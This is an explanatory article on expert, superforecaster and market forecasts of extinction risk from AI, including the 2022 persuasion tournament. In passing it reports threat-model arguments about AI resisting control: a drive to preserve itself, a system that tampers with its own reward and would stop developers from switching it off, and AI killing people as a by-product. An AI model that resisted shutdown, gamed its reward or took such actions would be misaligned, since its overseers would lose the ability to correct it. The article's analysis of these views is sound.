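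O'Donovan and colleagues' sample is larger than AI Impacts', but a smaller share of the people invited gave usable responses. They invited 99,516 authors of online research papers, offered no payment and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4%. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI-driven misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3.4% is a share of people, so it can't be compared with a probability of extinction.

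These findings are in some tension. A 5% chance that everyone dies or permanently loses power is far greater than the risk most people accept from any other technology. If researchers firmly believed in a risk that large, we might expect more of them to name it first. Perhaps many of them write 5% to mean that they can't rule it out, and don't act on it as they would on a measured 5% risk from a drug. We can't confirm this from the free-text answers, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask the same people for probabilities.

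### Tools or agents

To investigate the reasons for the disagreement, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through a fellowship programme.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs. Academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong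 agreement).

Many of the experts knew little about the arguments that AI is dangerous. Field asked them about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI to seek power. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

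Field suggests that some skepticism comes from ignorance of the research, but his data only partly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The influence could also run the other way, since people who dismiss a danger have little reason to study it. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including an explanation of the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, and he found no clear difference between the texts. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments.

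These results make "AI expert" a less useful label than it sounds. Most people who build AI systems haven't studied how one might cause a catastrophe, so a survey of them gets broad technical knowledge but casual answers about risk. People who have studied the question give more considered answers, but they were probably worried already, since that is why most of them chose the subject.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

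Wording also affects answers from the public. As part of their work on the 2022 tournament, Karger and his colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction. The median was 5% when people answered in percent, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they first saw examples of unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, one of the examples was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

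A person may believe that extinction is very unlikely without having a number in mind. On a percentage scale, she may think of the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and pick a low one, such as 5. If she has just read the lightning example and feels that extinction is even less likely, she has to answer below 1 in 300,000. Her belief is the same in both cases, but it is too vague to determine a number, so her answer depends on how the question is asked. Psychologists use the term anchoring when people start from a number in front of them and don't move far enough away from it. The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which had more effect.

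The lower answer isn't necessarily the more sensible one. It is about 1/600 of the 0.004% chance that the tournament's forecasters gave for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes. People who don't know how to express a small probability can guess too low as well as too high.

Nobody has shown that AI researchers would react in the same way. AI Impacts argues that they probably wouldn't:

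- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that these were also attempts to express a tiny number.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject will have met other examples of rare events, yet their estimates are similar or somewhat higher.
- As far as Grace knows, only this one experiment has found the effect.

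The point about whole numbers is not convincing, because members of the public could also answer 0 or 1 and their median was still 5%. The high answers are better evidence. People who write 50% seem to mean that extinction is a real possibility, and rewording the question probably wouldn't lower their answers to one in a million. But we can't infer much from this about people who wrote 2% or 5%, and the median depends on them. The estimates of people who have thought about the risk longest are hard to interpret, because those people have also read more of other people's estimates, many of which are around 5% or 10%.

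*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says more cautiously that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though their training with numbers may protect them somewhat. Despite that training, their forecast date for full automation shifted by 69 years when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could settle much of this by asking some researchers for odds in its next survey.

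For now, it is risky to compare the survey's 5% with a number from a study that used another format. Comparing experts with superforecasters within the 2022 tournament is safer, because both groups answered the same questions in the same form. Both also saw the same list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', so if the list acted as an anchor, it influenced the experts much more.

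## The case for prediction markets, and how to reward forecasts that cannot be checked

A researcher who writes 5% on a survey loses nothing if the right answer was 0.5%. In a prediction market, anyone who spots such a mistake can make money from it at the expense of whoever made it.

In early November 2026, people were betting on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on how much the AI company would be worth when it first sold shares to the public. A "yes" contract for a value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and a "no" contract cost 37.3 cents. The correct contract pays a dollar, so buying "yes" makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 68.3%, and buying "no" only for someone who puts it below 62.7% (100 minus 37.3). Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%.

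A trader who learns something that raises her estimate of the chance to 80% can expect to make 11.7 cents on each "yes" contract, and her purchases push the price up towards her estimate. She doesn't have to explain herself or persuade anyone. Confident people can stake more than doubtful ones, and people who are regularly wrong have less and less to bet with.

Markets are less precise about very unlikely events. A "no" contract for a value above $2.50 trillion cost 99.8 cents, so someone certain of being right could earn only 0.2 cents, perhaps after waiting until the end of 2027. A savings account would pay more. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price that is a fraction of a percentage point too high, and the superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction is only 0.38%.

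### Real money, play money and no money

Polymarket and the American exchange Kalshi use real money. Manifold uses play money, so its traders compete mainly for reputation. Almost any Manifold user can open a market on almost anything. Metaculus pools the probabilities that its users enter and scores the users afterwards. It isn't a market, so its forecasts aren't prices, and a user can't give an opinion more weight by betting more.

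Hadshar lists two Metaculus forecasts for 2100 from around the time of the 2022 tournament. One gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would cut the human population by more than a tenth, and the other gave a 1.9% chance of extinction. Both fall between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median in the tournament, but they are too old to show what Metaculus users think now.

Markets on AGI depend heavily on wording, because somebody has to decide who gets paid. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether that forecast can be scored, points out that it came without a definition. The LEAP panel specified what AGI had to be able to do, and at what cost, before asking its experts for a date, and their median was 2050. A trader who saw a market at 30% for "AGI by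 2027" would have to guess how strict the judge would be as well as how fast AI will improve.

### Why nobody can price extinction

No one could collect on a contract that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct. The contract is therefore worthless even to someone who is sure that extinction is coming, so its price should fall to almost zero whatever traders believe.

A market could also estimate the probability of extinction by selling a contract that pays a dollar if humanity still exists in 2100, but this would barely reward traders for being right. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar due in 2100 is worth only about 5.5 cents today, since 1/1.04⁷⁴ is about 0.055. If the market accepts the AI experts' 3% and ignores every other danger, the contract costs 5.32 cents. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% would value it at 5.47 cents. By buying it, they would expect to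 earn about 4.04% a year instead of 4%, and most of today's traders would be dead before it paid out. The exchange could compensate traders for waiting by paying interest on their stakes, but the extra profit would be just as small.

A market on an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would have survivors to pay, but its price would depend on the value of money afterwards as well as the chance of the event. If a trader puts the chance at 10% but expects a dollar to be worth half as much to him after the catastrophe as it would be without one, he shouldn't pay more than about 5.3 cents for a "yes" contract that pays a dollar. If he expects to need the money desperately, he might pay more than 10 cents.

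Rewarding forecasters with points or reputation has a similar flaw. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0% chance can never lose points for it, because nobody will be left to score her if she is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the possibility that superforecasters give low answers partly out of habit, because they are used to markets and tournaments, which can't penalize such answers. It adds that domain experts may be biased towards whatever answer protects their reputation. The 2022 tournament reduced the problem by paying mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller disasters that might come first.

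### Betting on something nearer

If traders can't bet on extinction, they can bet on events that would make it more or less likely. It is hard to find events that would change people's forecasts much. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight forecasters with strong records then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100.

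Their measure of a question's value combines how likely the event is with how much it would change a forecaster's estimate. An event that would multiply the estimate by fifty is a poor question if it almost certainly won't happen, because the forecaster will probably learn nothing from it. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether AI systems would take over official decisions on a large scale, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adults from voting. It scored 3.55% out of a possible 100%, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass for human in conversation.

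Even the best question, on whether AI will cause large numbers of deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored only 6.34%. A perfectly accurate market on that question could still leave most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved. The eight forecasters also answered very quickly, and all were fairly skeptical about AI risk. The worried experts found questions about whether AI does what its developers intend more useful than the superforecasters did, so the two groups would probably interpret the same market price differently.

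In conditional markets, a more ambitious idea, traders bet on an outcome on the assumption that something else happens first, and everyone gets their money back if it doesn't. A government could compare the price of "AI catastrophe if we pass a licensing law" with the price of "AI catastrophe if we don't", but the difference would also reflect the circumstances in which governments pass such laws, not just the law's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. A forecaster may believe that a mandate saves lives and still expect more deaths where there is one, because governments impose mandates when a pandemic is bad. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column *Mantic Monday 11/15* highlighted this as an argument its writer had previously missed.

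The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 2% risk. A licensing law would halve either risk. Congress has an 80% chance of passing it if AI is dangerous, because there will be alarming accidents, and a 20% chance if AI is fairly safe.

- If the law passes, AI is probably the dangerous kind, and the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.
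- If the law fails, AI is probably the safe kind, and the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

Accurate prices would make a law that halves the risk look harmful. Karger, Monrad and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This question removes the confusion, but nobody can observe the answer, so a market cannot settle bets on it.

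### What interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for the information in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation and are set in a market far larger than any prediction market. These rates depend on how much people want to save. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, and some will want to borrow against their future wealth. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have little reason to save. Either expectation should raise real rates, because it would take a higher return to attract savings.

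A standard formula in economics shows the size of these effects:

r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. If growth stayed at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction were 3%, the rate would be 6%.

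Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and his co-authors wrote. They thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that period or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The academic version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), proposes using asset prices to forecast when the technology will arrive.

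The idea avoids the worst problem with extinction contracts, because a trader can profit while everyone is still alive. If she thinks rates are too low, she can bet against long-term bonds and collect when other investors come to agree with her. A rise in the real rate from 1.5% to 3% would cut the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 36%.

The argument that AI will lead to high interest rates faces several objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring more of what people already buy, or things no money can buy today. If AI might produce a drug that adds twenty healthy years to a life, a dollar could be worth more in 2050 than now, and people would have a reason to save for it. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, even if the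 economy is about to boom.

The link between expecting extinction and borrowing more is weaker still. Someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end will be ruined if it doesn't, and few people seem to do this. Under the theory, rates would rise even without heavy borrowing if many people saved a little less. But someone who gives extinction a 10% chance still has to plan for the 90% chance that it doesn't happen.

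A bigger problem is that interest rates are too imprecise a measure to settle the dispute between experts and superforecasters. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3% chance of extinction would add 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add 0.005. Long-term rates often move by more than that in a day. To raise rates by one percentage point, extinction would need a yearly chance of about 1%, or 26% over thirty years. Low rates are therefore some evidence against explosive economic growth in the near term, and against very high estimates of near-term extinction risk, if investors have thought about the question at all.

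The low rates seem to conflict with the LEAP panel, whose experts expect AGI around 2050 if it comes. Both could be right if AI can do nearly all desk work by then and the economy still grows at about its usual pace.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring gives up on the event itself and pays forecasters for agreeing with other good forecasters. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong records and divide them at random into two teams that can't communicate.
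2. Each person studies the question and predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organisers work out both medians and pay people more the closer they came to the other team's.

Suppose the question is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The members of one team answer 1%, 2% and 6%, so their median is 2%. On the other team, Anna had predicted that this median would be 3%, and Ben had predicted 8%. Anna was off by one percentage point and Ben by six, so if the penalty is the square of the error, Anna's is 1 and Ben's is 36. Both can learn their penalties the same day instead of in 2100.

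Anna has never met the other team, but she knows its members are careful people with good track records who are trying to predict her answer. If she expects them to look for the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth.

This is only one of the game's possible equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. The first two outcomes are no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the serious work and the prize goes only to people whose answers match, because the others must then do the work too to win.

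Private information is another weakness. If Anna has read an important article in a language that few people know, she should ignore it when she predicts the answer of a team that hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers should keep the teams anonymous.

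The method has the most trouble when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. In Karger and colleagues' model, people care about the truth as well as the prize. Let t be Anna's own estimate, m her prediction of the others' average, α the weight she puts on the truth and π the weight of the prize. She loses α(f − t)² + π(f − m)² by answering f, and the loss is smallest at

f = (αt + πm)/(α + π).

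If Anna believes 10%, expects the others to say 2% and cares equally about truth and money, she should answer 6%. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, which gives Anna no reason to expect the others to differ from her. But people who argue about AI risk know that others disagree with them. The 2022 tournament addressed this by asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of what others would say. Only the prediction earned a reciprocal score, however, so their own estimates went unrewarded.

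### Does it make people more accurate?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would be resolved within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and the price of oil. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups. The first group competed for prizes for accuracy, and the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win the same prizes by lottery, regardless of accuracy.

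The first two groups did about equally well, with median error scores of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better. The lottery group scored −0.34. On a second measure that also covered how people expressed their uncertainty, the group that tried to match the panel did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy. Still, paying people to match good forecasters produced clearly better forecasts than not paying them for their answers.

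*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that this wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of known expert forecasters who weren't predicting theirs in return. The panel was also good at these questions, with a median score of −0.87, so matching it was a sensible way to get close to the truth. For extinction caused by AI, nobody knows whether the panel's forecasts are accurate, and if all its members make the same mistake, the method rewards participants for repeating it.

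The researchers also used the method to rank policies against COVID-19, with two teams of a dozen strong forecasters. That study can't show whether the rankings were accurate, because nobody could observe how many people would have died under each policy.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock were fairly cautious when they proposed using the method for existential risks in 2022. They called it a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of checking forecasts against events. They wanted tournaments to pair each question about the distant future with one about other people's forecasts, and to trust scores on the second question only where those scores also helped to predict things that can be checked.

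### The best predictors were less worried

In the 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other, the people who best predicted everyone else's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar reports, both for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score and for the whole group.

| | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
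|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Experts and superforecasters with high scores disagree much less than the full groups do. The experts' median forecast for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' in the full groups, but less than three times among the top-scoring fifth of each group. If skill at predicting other people reflects good judgment in general, this is an argument for trusting the lower numbers.

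The expert figure is weak evidence, because the median of five people is one person's answer. Superforecasters also had an advantage, because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another and may know what other superforecasters think. Hadshar's results fit that explanation. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

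People also tend to assume that others think as they do. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. They interpret this as a sign of biased reasoning. It may be, but a person can misjudge what her colleagues believe and still be right about AI. If only one astronomer had spotted an approaching asteroid, and she assumed that other astronomers had seen it too, she would do badly at reciprocal scoring.

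Familiarity and typical opinions don't explain everything, though. The superforecasters with the best scores had a median estimate for extinction less than a quarter of their group's, so they weren't typical of the group, and something else about them was associated with low estimates.

People with high reciprocal scores were less worried about long-run risk, but probably not because they were better forecasters in general. If that were the reason, we would expect the more accurate forecasters to have been less worried too. But when 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-run risk. Hadshar does mention evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also do better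 on short-range questions.

### When a share of votes became a probability

Asking people to predict other people's answers can also confuse readers, and even the researchers. In 2025 the LEAP panel's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. It then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match at that time. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress.

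The probability a forecaster gives to rapid progress is different from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose Clara thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so she answers 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Dan is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects a quarter of the panel to say it was, so he answers 25%. Their answers are almost the same, although Clara's probability of rapid progress is 20% and Dan's is zero.

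The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute planned to score by squared error, so Clara would do best to give the average, 26%. With absolute error, she would have done best to give the median, 10%. Probably few panelists worked this out at the end of a question more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted reading the question as a request for a probability. Nobody can now tell how many answers were probabilities and how many were shares of votes.

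Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025. By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one of the report's 18 questions.

The institute defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can score the forecasts by counting the votes. Ezra Karger added that a stubborn panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still give a useful prediction of what the others will say. A critic replied that a single number can't separate what someone believes about AI from what they believe about the panel. The critic suggested asking first for the person's own probability of each scenario and then for a prediction about the panel, though only the second could be scored.

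## The 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to bring experts and superforecasters to an agreement, but according to Astral Codex Ten, it failed. The experts knew their subjects and the superforecasters had good records, so months of argument should have led both groups to a better answer than either had at the start.

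Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's article swaps the two figures, but its table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so more than 80 superforecasters must have taken part. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Others worked on dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes four stages:

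1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other directly.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last revisions.

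The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to forecast the main risks to humanity and a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on topics such as spending on AI. The organisers could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against actual outcomes, and they used reciprocal scoring for later dates. They also gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so a persuasive but misleading argument wasn't supposed to win.

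Karger thinks the participants wrote more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the results. But 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. That leaves about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts.

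### The forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament.

| By | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. We would expect the ratio to shrink like this if the groups disagreed partly about timing. Someone who thinks AI can't become dangerous before 2060 will see almost no chance of extinction by 2030, but may see quite a high chance by 2100. The early figures may also mean little, because forecasters could write either 0.0001% or 0.02% to mean "practically impossible".

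The groups also disagreed about risks other than AI. The next table compares their median forecasts for 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, except in the rows for all causes and natural causes, which cover experts in general.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
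| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the relative gap between their forecasts of nuclear extinction was almost as wide. An explanation that applies only to AI, such as the superforecasters' dislike of technological hype, can't account for the nuclear gap.

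Biological risks are harder to compare because the institute kept questions about the worst engineered diseases out of the main tournament and asked about them in a separate survey. Its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The superforecasters' medians for natural and engineered diseases together come to 1.8% for a catastrophe and 0.012% for extinction. For a severe natural pandemic by 2100, Astral Codex Ten reports 4% from superforecasters and 8% from experts. It estimates a historical base rate of about 20% and argues that both groups were right to go lower, since medicine has improved. Forecasters had centuries of plagues to look back on for this question, and the two groups differed by a factor of two instead of eight.

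People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so some of the disagreement about AI may have been about how fragile the world is.

### What the teams argued about

Each team wrote a summary of its members' reasons, and Hadshar collected the main ones. Some skeptics doubted that powerful AI would arrive in time. They thought making existing models larger might not be enough, and noted that earlier predictions of AGI had failed. One team expected sabotage, such as the deliberate corruption of training data, to slow the technology down. Forecasters who were more worried replied that progress kept beating expectations. One named several recent systems, including PaLM and AlphaCode, and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered such abilities very unlikely by 2022.

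The groups' forecasts of AI capabilities were closer than these arguments suggest. The experts' median year for an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. Their medians for AI having written three New York Times bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2–3%. Karger thinks this difference helps explain the gap between their risk forecasts. A superforecaster could expect very capable AI and still expect companies and governments to adopt it gradually and keep it under control.

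The most common argument against extinction was that killing almost everyone is extremely difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another argued that an AI system would have as little reason to hunt down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea as to exterminate the world's raccoons, since both pose little or no threat to it.

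Others replied that an AI system might kill people without hunting them. It might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either would kill the villagers along with everyone else. Several AI systems might also fight one another and wipe out humanity as a by-product.

This argument explains little of the gap, though it takes up a lot of space in the summaries. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, which is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

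The risk from AI depends heavily on what people do. The skeptics expected governments to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, because a slightly faster decision isn't worth the risk of a misread sensor. They also expected regulation once the danger became clear. One team pointed out that an AI system trying to seize mines and chip factories would face the armed forces of several nuclear powers.

The worried forecasters thought people would gradually hand over control to AI because armies want faster decisions and companies want lower costs. One team's AI expert described a system that learns to tamper with its own reward, the signal it is trained to increase. Its developers would want to switch it off, so it would have a reason to stop them. Another team was concerned that safety research was falling behind. In an earlier forecasting contest, people had underestimated AI's progress on most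 tests but overestimated it on the one test somewhat related to safety.

In the tournament's four months, neither side could check its guesses about what armies and regulators would do. Carlsmith and Good Judgment's superforecasters later disagreed about the same question, whether people could keep control of AI.

### Assuming AGI by 2070

If the groups differed only about when AGI would arrive, their forecasts should be similar when both assume the same date. The institute tested this after the tournament in a survey that 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. It also asked them to assume "transformative AI", which it defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

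| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 2 |

The figures without an assumption come from the tournament forecasts of people who also took the survey, so they differ from the full groups' 0.38% and 3%.

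Assuming AGI by 2070 narrows the gap from a factor of nine to six, so different timelines seem to explain part of it, but not most. Moving the deadline to 2200 narrows it much more. Many superforecasters apparently thought AGI could be dangerous but the danger would take longer to develop.

Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the survey's conditional question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause. In the tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts in all fields, the same figures as in the table's second row. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from counting nuclear war and other dangers rather than from assuming AGI.

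### Where they would spend the money

Both groups still gave AI priority. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything. AI received the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

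The exception fits their forecasts, since they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%). Hadshar suggests they considered AI underfunded compared with what the world already spends on other risks. A forecaster can put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1% and still want to spend the next dollar on reducing it. The two groups' disagreement may therefore matter less for a small charity than for a government considering costly restrictions on AI.

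### Should they have moved?

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the whole tournament. The organisers can't say whether the groups moved closer on the shorter-range questions, because too few people had answered those at the start, which Karger calls a flaw in the project.

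Even perfectly rational people might not have agreed, because people who start with different probabilities can accept all the same arguments and still disagree. Suppose two doctors look at the same X-ray, and one puts the chance of a tumour at 0.38% and the other at 3%. Both then accept a colleague's argument that doubles the odds. The first doctor's estimate rises to 0.76% and the second's to 5.8%, which is still almost eight times higher.

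But each doctor has also learned what the other thinks. If each trusts the other's judgment as much as her own, both should end up at about 1%, the geometric mean of their odds. The experts and superforecasters did not converge like this. Each group must have thought that the other's judgment deserved very little weight, or that it had already taken the other's knowledge into account.

In their 2025 article in the International Journal of Forecasting, Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when a bad score was less likely to embarrass them. Someone who makes a wild forecast about next year may soon look foolish, but probably won't live to see a forecast about 2100 scored. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts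 about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The pattern fits the theory, but it also fits the more flattering theory that forecasters honestly expect AI to become dangerous later. Someone who expects this to happen around 2050 would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The tournament report found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for three tests of AI performance in 2030, which we would expect under either theory.

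A distant deadline can't be enough by itself to make forecasters disagree. The groups agreed about asteroids and, according to Astral Codex Ten, about how much the planet would warm, although nobody will score those forecasts soon either. Distant deadlines may lead to disagreement only where there is also little data, as with AI.

The same bias could equally have affected the superforecasters, because a person who says 0.38% is as safe from embarrassment as one who says 30%. The finding about extreme long-range forecasts concerns the worried forecasters, so it can't show that the skeptics reasoned better.

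### Other reasons for the deadlock

Participants have blamed the tournament itself. In the comments on Hadshar's article, one recalls people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Another, in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the reasoning behind the forecast had faded from memory. That participant had a dozen teammates, "mostly anonymous usernames", who left hasty notes.

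Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters most concerned about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. In his account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a teammate who couldn't see how AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other doubts that never came up.

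These complaints make it plausible that many people never properly heard the other side. However, the most active participants barely changed their views either. They may also have been the most committed, so this isn't conclusive, but low effort can't be the whole explanation.

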